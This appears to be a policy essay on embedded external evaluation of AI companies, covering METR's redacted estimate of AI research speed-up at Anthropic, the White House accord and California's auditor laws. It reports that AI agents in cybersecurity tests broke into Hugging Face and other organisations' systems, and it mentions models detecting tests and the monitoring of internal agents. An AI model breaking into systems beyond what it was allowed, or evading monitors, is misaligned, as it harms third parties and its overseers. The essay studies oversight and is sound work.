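In autumn 2026 two AI companies began admitting outside evaluators early in development, by private agreement. Until recently, evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing at that point: a company's own staff may use a model long before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in this kind of work, but its point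 about timing is hard to dispute.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). On 18 September Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October it announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

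### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but did not keep that promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the assessors, calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made more specific complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the staff's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would probably deter an employee who wanted to report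 a problem discreetly.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of standards is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Altman's promise set a criterion, and anyone who has worked in an office can roughly tell whether an evaluator has what an employee has. A better defence is that these evaluations are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

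The terms also differ in what the public will get to read:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models try to undermine human control of them | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
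| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may disclose about this | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this and the redactions affected the conclusions |

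The ban on publishing results about internal models defeats part of the purpose of embedding. Transluce will study at least one such model, but only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is a useful protection. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

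### How METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speedup matters because a company whose models do much of its research might produce more dangerous models faster than anyone can check them.

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined employee surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's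 internal systems or unreleased models. Nine of the eleven weeks fell before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave quite different answers:

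| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress in 12 months, measured at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 13 months |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 35 months |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

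It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, with other factors more important in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, then AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, such as a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. Research also involves choosing which problem to work on, and METR's figure may not apply to that. The summary line on the story by AP (2026) omits this qualification and says only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

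### Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to describe which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

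That reason is serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would also show rivals how to speed up theirs, which might make the danger worse. But the same reason could be given for redacting evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers have no way to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Other researchers might have read it differently, but they can't see it.

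In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because their safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, six weeks before this assessment came out. She thinks outsiders should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and companies can learn what works elsewhere. She adds that publication lets people judge the evaluators, which matters because a company could easily hire a friendly one if the public saw only a verdict.

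METR's November assessment only partly meets her test. It gave readers the main estimate, its range and the reasons for doubting it, not just a verdict, but nobody outside could repeat the whole analysis. Her argument for letting companies learn from one another is also stronger for monitoring agents, where everyone benefits if rivals copy a better method, than for doing AI research faster.

### The company's own threshold as the criterion

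There is no agreed limit on how much acceleration is acceptable, so METR used one from Anthropic's own safety policy, an early-warning threshold for AI that automates the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

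METR could reach this view because it had read the private version of the company's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to two.

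An evaluator with access to both versions can find a gap like this without a technical standard. In May, METR (2026) had done a similar review of the same part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR criticised this, along with the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this.

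The threshold worked less well as a pass mark. There was no agreed method for measuring against it, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 ran from well below a limit of two to well above it. The result also depends on whether one counts all the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR's figures would give about 1.9 for all the acceleration and 1.7 for the part AI caused, both just under two and very uncertain.

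Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The update may well be an improvement, but it means the company set the limit, revised it and assessed itself against it before METR gave an opinion.

### A review with a veto, and an inquiry into a break-in

METR reviewed a different section of the same August report, on much weaker terms. The section covered misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026)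 describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether the company had left out evidence against it.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions. The review with the veto thus stayed intact, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence. This is weak evidence about which was more independent, because an evaluator who has seen only a company's own argument has fewer secrets to reveal.

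A veto does harm by keeping reviews from being published. A reader who sees ten favourable reviews can't tell whether the company blocked an eleventh, and METR can attach its statement about redactions only to a published review. METR's newer terms removed this problem. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff who began working there in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

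In August, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Because the break-in had already happened, METR could look for answers in records of what the agents had done. According to METR's summary, the investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The break-in was already public, but METR could add an independent explanation of it. That required no pass mark, because nobody was arguing that it was acceptable for agents to break into another company. Another team with the same records could probably check what the agents did, but explaining why they did it takes interpretation, so the method matters more. According to Cotra, METR published an appendix on its methodology but not its code or the prompts it used. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She says investigations like this can't publish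 everything because they have limited staff and must work around confidential information.

Preparing for an outside investigation can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with it when they noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

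The same incidents show that evaluators need to be competent, because a badly run evaluation can cause harm as well as miss it. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

### Who pays, and what they get

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the devices and office space.

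Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but these evaluators still need the company's permission to work. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant each request for more access. An evaluator who hopes to do a second, deeper assessment has some reason not to offend the company, just as Gujarat's pollution auditors had reason not to offend the plants that hired them. METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic, which is evidence that it has resisted this pressure at least once.

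Accenture's position is harder to defend. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this contract, but it has built its work around Claude Code and so has an interest in the tool's reputation.

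Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better and says it pays its evaluators directly because neither exists yet. That seems reasonable only as a temporary arrangement. The Gujarat trial combined pooled payment with random assignment and re-measurement, while Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators.

Goodfire is the clearest case where "evaluator" may be the wrong word. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The Frontier Model Forum would call such work supplementation, in which outsiders add skills the company lacks, as distinct from confirming the company's own tests or testing its claims by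 other methods. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI safer, but users and insurers should not treat it as an independent opinion.

### Why the results are hard to compare

METR's range supports the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about comparability. One team working on one company's data got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it did the analysis. If a second team reported 1.4 for OpenAI, nobody could tell whether AI was speeding up research less at OpenAI or the team had made different analytical choices. A government that wanted to impose a limit on every company would need to settle those choices first.

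Repeating an evaluation would help, but the Forum describes several obstacles. The second team needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which companies may consider secret. Models also give different answers to the same question, so even a faithful repetition won't produce exactly the same results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

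OpenAI's four assessors won't provide such a check soon, because OpenAI has mostly given them different questions. Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. But they have different evidence and terms. If Apollo finds a problem and METR doesn't, the reason could be a difference in the models, methods or access.

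Some findings can be useful even if they can't be compared across companies. An evaluator who finds a way around one company's monitoring, for example, can report it without knowing how well other companies' monitoring works. METR has stress-tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and the two have provisionally agreed on another such exercise, according to Mowshowitz. METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring, so it has now looked for the same kind of weakness at two companies. To compare them fairly, it would need similar time and access at both.

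## The White House accord and California's auditor laws

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators when they and four other companies made a similar but less specific promise to the White House. President Trump and the companies' executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

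The accord is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
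3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The outside auditor therefore has a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company's control flags every attempt by a model to reach the internet, but that check would not cover a danger for which the company has no control.

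The accord creates no legal duties. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms similarly. The accord states that making the measures law may eventually make sense.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. Under the accord, the companies that build the models would agree on the standards among themselves, whereas shipowners held only a third of the seats on the committee that wrote London's ship rules in 1834.

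### The December timetable

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to chair the SEC. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

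| By | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene an independent committee of the board to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

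These commitments are voluntary too, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and an auditor who started on 1 January and took as long would finish in the second half of March. Most of the board committees would therefore hold their first reviews without an outside audit, unless they could use an evaluation already under way.

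Anthropic apparently counts embedded evaluation towards the accord's pledge, since it mentioned the accord when it announced that METR had started work. OpenAI could presumably do the same with the work of its four assessors.

Each company will write its own minimum standards, and may finish them after it has hired an auditor. That order lets the auditor object to a weak standard before the company adopts it. But an auditor who helps to write the standards will later judge their own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The standards may also vary so much that practices that pass at one company would fail at another.

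### An auditor with no job description

The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors. Her interest is a reason to be careful with her remedies, but little reason to doubt that the accord lacks these definitions, since anyone can check its one-page list of commitments.

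Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the firm helped design the controls, readers should doubt its objectivity. If the major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for a broader endorsement, as one buyer did with Windows NT's security rating.

She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' own work. Nearly all of this could be in place before anyone agrees how much risk from a model is acceptable. She also wants assessors to use defined criteria, which could at first come from a company's internal standards. The American surgeons' Minimum Standard of 1919 also fitted on one page, but it at least required a hospital's doctors to be licensed graduates.

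### No company in California has to hire an auditor

On 9 September, three weeks before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI, CIO Dive reported. The texts of the laws clearly do not make audits compulsory, though press accounts have differed on this.

The first law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. In the text published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the duties fall on auditors and a state agency, and no clause requires a developer to hire an auditor.

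Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. For frontier companies, the most relevant state law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which California passed in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

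Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to have two executives approve the results before release. An auditor checks the last 12 releases and finds complete test records for all of them, but only one executive's signature for the fourth. The auditor can report this breach without knowing how much help with a weapon is too much. The audit would establish whether the company kept its promise, but a reader would still have to judge whether the promise was good enough.

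An evaluation that only measures what a model can do may not be a covered audit. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic improves its models probably would not qualify, but a review of whether Anthropic had followed its published framework probably would. Auditors whom companies hire under the accord will probably have to register in California from 2029 if they examine controls that SB 53 requires a company to maintain.

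### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor must supply contact details, a list of the state laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also describe its operating procedure, name any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

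The law sets no examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. In this respect the register demands less than New York did when it began licensing accountants in 1896. The rules on conduct are more demanding:

| Matter | What a registered auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Methods | Follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" |
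| Competence | Assign a team that together has the knowledge and skills for the particular audit |
| Conflicts | Refuse the audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity |
| Own work | Refuse to audit anything it materially designed, built or operated for the company |
| Staff | Keep off the audit anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject |
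| Report | State the scope, results, evidence and possible remedies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards |
| Limits | State what it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access |
| Records | Keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years |

Under the clause on methods, auditors doing covered audits in California need not wait for technical standards. The other rules apply whether or not such standards exist.

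These rules would make some current arrangements awkward. Accenture would have to explain why being the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool does not impair its objectivity. If Goodfire's research for OpenAI led it to help design a new safety control, it could not audit that control. Apollo negotiated with OpenAI for the right to explain the limits of its work. AB 1405 would give every registered auditor a similar right without negotiation, by requiring auditors to report gaps in access.

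The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts would have started in 2027 and barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the audit lasts, so an auditor can write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

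A more serious weakness is that the auditor needs to give the report only to the company. The law doesn't require the auditor to publish the findings or to warn the state about dangerous ones. British lift examiners, by contrast, must report serious defects to the authorities, and company auditors must report problems to the shareholders. The accord has much the same weakness, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

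Enforcement will depend heavily on complaints. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish its employees for doing so. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But people outside the company will find it hard to complain about a report they have never seen.

The register may also be expensive. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier draft would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors shared the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large consulting firm could easily afford this, but a small nonprofit might stop doing covered audits. The state can avoid this by charging less and covering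 the difference.

### How SB 813 lost its standards

SB 813 goes further than a register because it creates a form of accreditation. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation, and the Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for these decisions and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation.

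The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI model, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the agency can designate two organisations that measure the same risk differently. ISO/IEC 17025 also lets accredited laboratories use their own methods, but it requires them to validate those methods. SB 813 has no equivalent requirement, though the agency could add one to its criteria.

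The bill began with a much stronger form of approval. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces its changes:

- In the first draft on AI, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court.
- The next draft reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.
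- Later drafts dropped the certificates and proposed a state commission, which was eventually to write standards for assessing AI models. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that audits could then have covered either compliance with state law or an "advanced safety standard".
- The final law has no commission, no state-written standards for assessing models and no presumption. A court may treat an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

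Another late change narrowed the audit. One draft defined it as a check on whether a model met state law's minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final version covers only the controls, processes and systems a developer needs to comply. This was probably realistic, because California had few technical requirements for a model to meet, but it moved the law away from evaluating the model itself, which is what most people want.

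Dropping the legal defence looks right. Developers would have chosen and paid the bodies whose certificates protected them in court, at a time when nobody could check whether a certificate meant anything. American regulators made a similar mistake with bond ratings. But without the defence, companies have less reason to volunteer for audits. A company may still want an audit to show a jury, but it can't know how much weight the jury will give it.

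Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, and on any changes to their governance or funding that bear on their independence. They may redact sensitive material but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. The reports will help outsiders compare methods, but they don't have to contain any findings about a company.

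### Auditors without rules, and rules without audits

The White House has a date for hiring auditors and no rules about them, while California has rules for auditors and nobody who must hire one:

| | White House accord | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Six companies, voluntarily | Anyone who sells or conducts covered audits | A state agency, and auditors that it designates |
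| Must a company have an audit? | It has promised to hire an auditor | No | No |
| Who may do it | Not defined | Registered auditors | Auditors may apply for designation |
| Who writes the criteria for the AI | The companies | State law and the company's own standards | Same as AB 1405, with metrics that each auditor proposes |
| Who receives the findings | A board committee | The company | No rule |
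| When it starts | 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2029 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

The history of company accounts gives more support to California's sequence, since rules and licences for auditors came decades before accounting standards. But Britain's Parliament introduced its first rules for auditors in 1844 together with compulsory audits, whereas California's rules will take effect two years after the accord's auditors start work. By 2029 those auditors and their clients will have settled habits about access, payment and secrecy, which a state agency may find hard to change.

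Neither design addresses the problem that made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable, where plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the results. In California the company will also choose the auditor and negotiate the fee. Banning payments that depend on the result prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to report what the company prefers.

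The Government Operations Agency could fix some of this without new legislation. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow any further professional standards on independence and competence that the agency adopts, and those standards might limit how long an auditor may serve one company. Random assignment would probably need a new law.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. A state that wants to go further could copy California's rules for auditors and add a duty to hire one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from state bills, federal bills and industry.

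### Accountants or AI specialists?

Much of the political disagreement is about who should vouch for the evaluators. The Trump administration wants companies to police themselves, so it has let them choose their own auditors. California wants a state agency to decide which auditors to recognize. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the state Senate passed the final version of the bill 37 to 0, but two members of its appropriations committee had opposed the January draft, which included the new commission.

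According to the same document, the source of the bill is Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations. California's agency will also take advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies may notice rules that favour one of them, but they all benefit if auditors are easy to satisfy.

Accountants are competing with AI specialists for this work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has started a joint offering with AIUC, the company behind a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. As Desai describes it, the offering combines that certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Testers will re-examine the agents every quarter, which should avoid the worst of the delays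 that made the Orange Book's ratings obsolete by the time they were issued. The offering is for agents, though, so a business could learn that its booking agent protects customers' data without learning whether the underlying model could help somebody make a weapon.

The AICPA grew out of the institute that told auditors in 1939 to watch companies count their inventory. Its members know how to trace a claim to a document, test whether a control operated all year and refuse to sign. These skills would help them check whether two executives approved a release. They are much less useful for finding out whether a model behaved well because it had noticed it was being tested, which is part of the expertise Anthropic wants from evaluators. Desai, whose own firm comes from the assurance side, concedes that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

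California's AB 1405 sets easier terms for accountants. Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards require competence and have been enforced for decades, but they were written for a different subject. If the agency concludes that an accounting firm has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its own procedures. The board, which licenses accountants, could therefore have to decide whether an audit team understood a frontier model well enough to examine it.

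## What an evaluator needs before technical standards exist

California's accountancy board may one day have to judge an audit team in a field that has no agreed tests. Assessors in earlier trades worked under similar conditions, but they acquired their rules in very different orders:

| Case | Outsiders first relied on it | First rules for assessors | First technical standard | First check on assessors | Who bore the cost of errors |
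|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, London | 1764 | 1834 | 1834 | 1799, a rival register | Underwriters, crews |
| Factory boilers, Britain | 1859 | None on record | 1902 | None on record | Insurers up to the sum insured, then workers and bystanders |
| Company accounts, Britain | Probably by 1886 | 1844 | After 1970 | 2004 | Shareholders, creditors |
| Company accounts, US | 1920s | 1896 | 1939 | 2002 | Investors, lenders |
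| Fire and electrical products, US | By 1903 | 1911 | 1903 | Expert councils, undated | Fire insurers, owners |
| Blood laboratories, US | Before 1945 | 1967 | 1950s–60s | 1945 | Patients |
| Hospitals, US | 1965 | None on record | 1919 | 1972 | Patients, Medicare |
| Bond ratings, US | 1909 | 1975, a list without entry criteria | None in common | None for decades | Investors |
| Pollution audits, Gujarat | Never shown | 1996 | Before 1996 | 2009, in a trial | People near the plants |
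| Secure computers, US | 1987 | By 1988 | 1983 | By 1988 | Government buyers |

In at least five of these cases, and probably in British company accounts too, outsiders relied on assessments before a common technical standard existed. Assessment can therefore come before standards, but relying on it that early may not have been wise, since doctors were relying on blood tests that were often wrong.

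The boiler insurers and Merrill's fire laboratory probably deserved much of the trust they received. In both cases, the assessor could examine the boiler or product directly, and the results were read by someone who would lose money if they were wrong. Who paid the assessor is a less reliable guide to its quality. Makers paid Merrill's laboratory, which still failed about half of their products, while issuers paid the agencies that overrated mortgage bonds. One difference may be that fire insurers wanted to know which products would burn, whereas many bond buyers only needed a grade that satisfied their regulator.

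Nobody could have known how good the assessors' work was without checking it, but such checks usually came decades late. Several found very poor work, notably in blood laboratories, hospital accreditation and Gujarat's pollution audits. People tend to set up checks when they already suspect a problem, so these findings may make assessors in general look worse than they were.

### The evaluators' own terms

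More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also leaders of evaluation groups that would get more work if companies agreed. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
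2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is time-limited and only protects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
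5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several current arrangements fall short. Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, and Apollo may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. The redaction clause is harder to apply. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence because that evidence could help rivals move faster, and a company could justify such a removal on grounds of either intellectual property or public safety. The letter would permit fewer reasons for redaction, but someone would still have to decide whether a reason was genuine.

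The letter offers AEF-1, a 2025 standard mainly about conduct, as an example of how to codify such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions: at least open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest and the protection of sensitive information.

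SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says that it applies these terms by asking for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can see what the model could do if somebody got past them. SecureBio must disclose in its public report if its access was inadequate. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not hide unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR's contract with Anthropic has a similar disclosure rule, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

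According to the AI Evaluator Forum, the early adopters of AEF-1 are Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which are evaluators. AEF-1 sets out what an evaluator should ask for, but a company that refuses hasn't broken any promise of its own.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AEF-1 requires "sufficient" technical access without specifying when each kind of access is necessary. Two evaluators could therefore both claim to follow AEF-1 despite having had very different levels of access.

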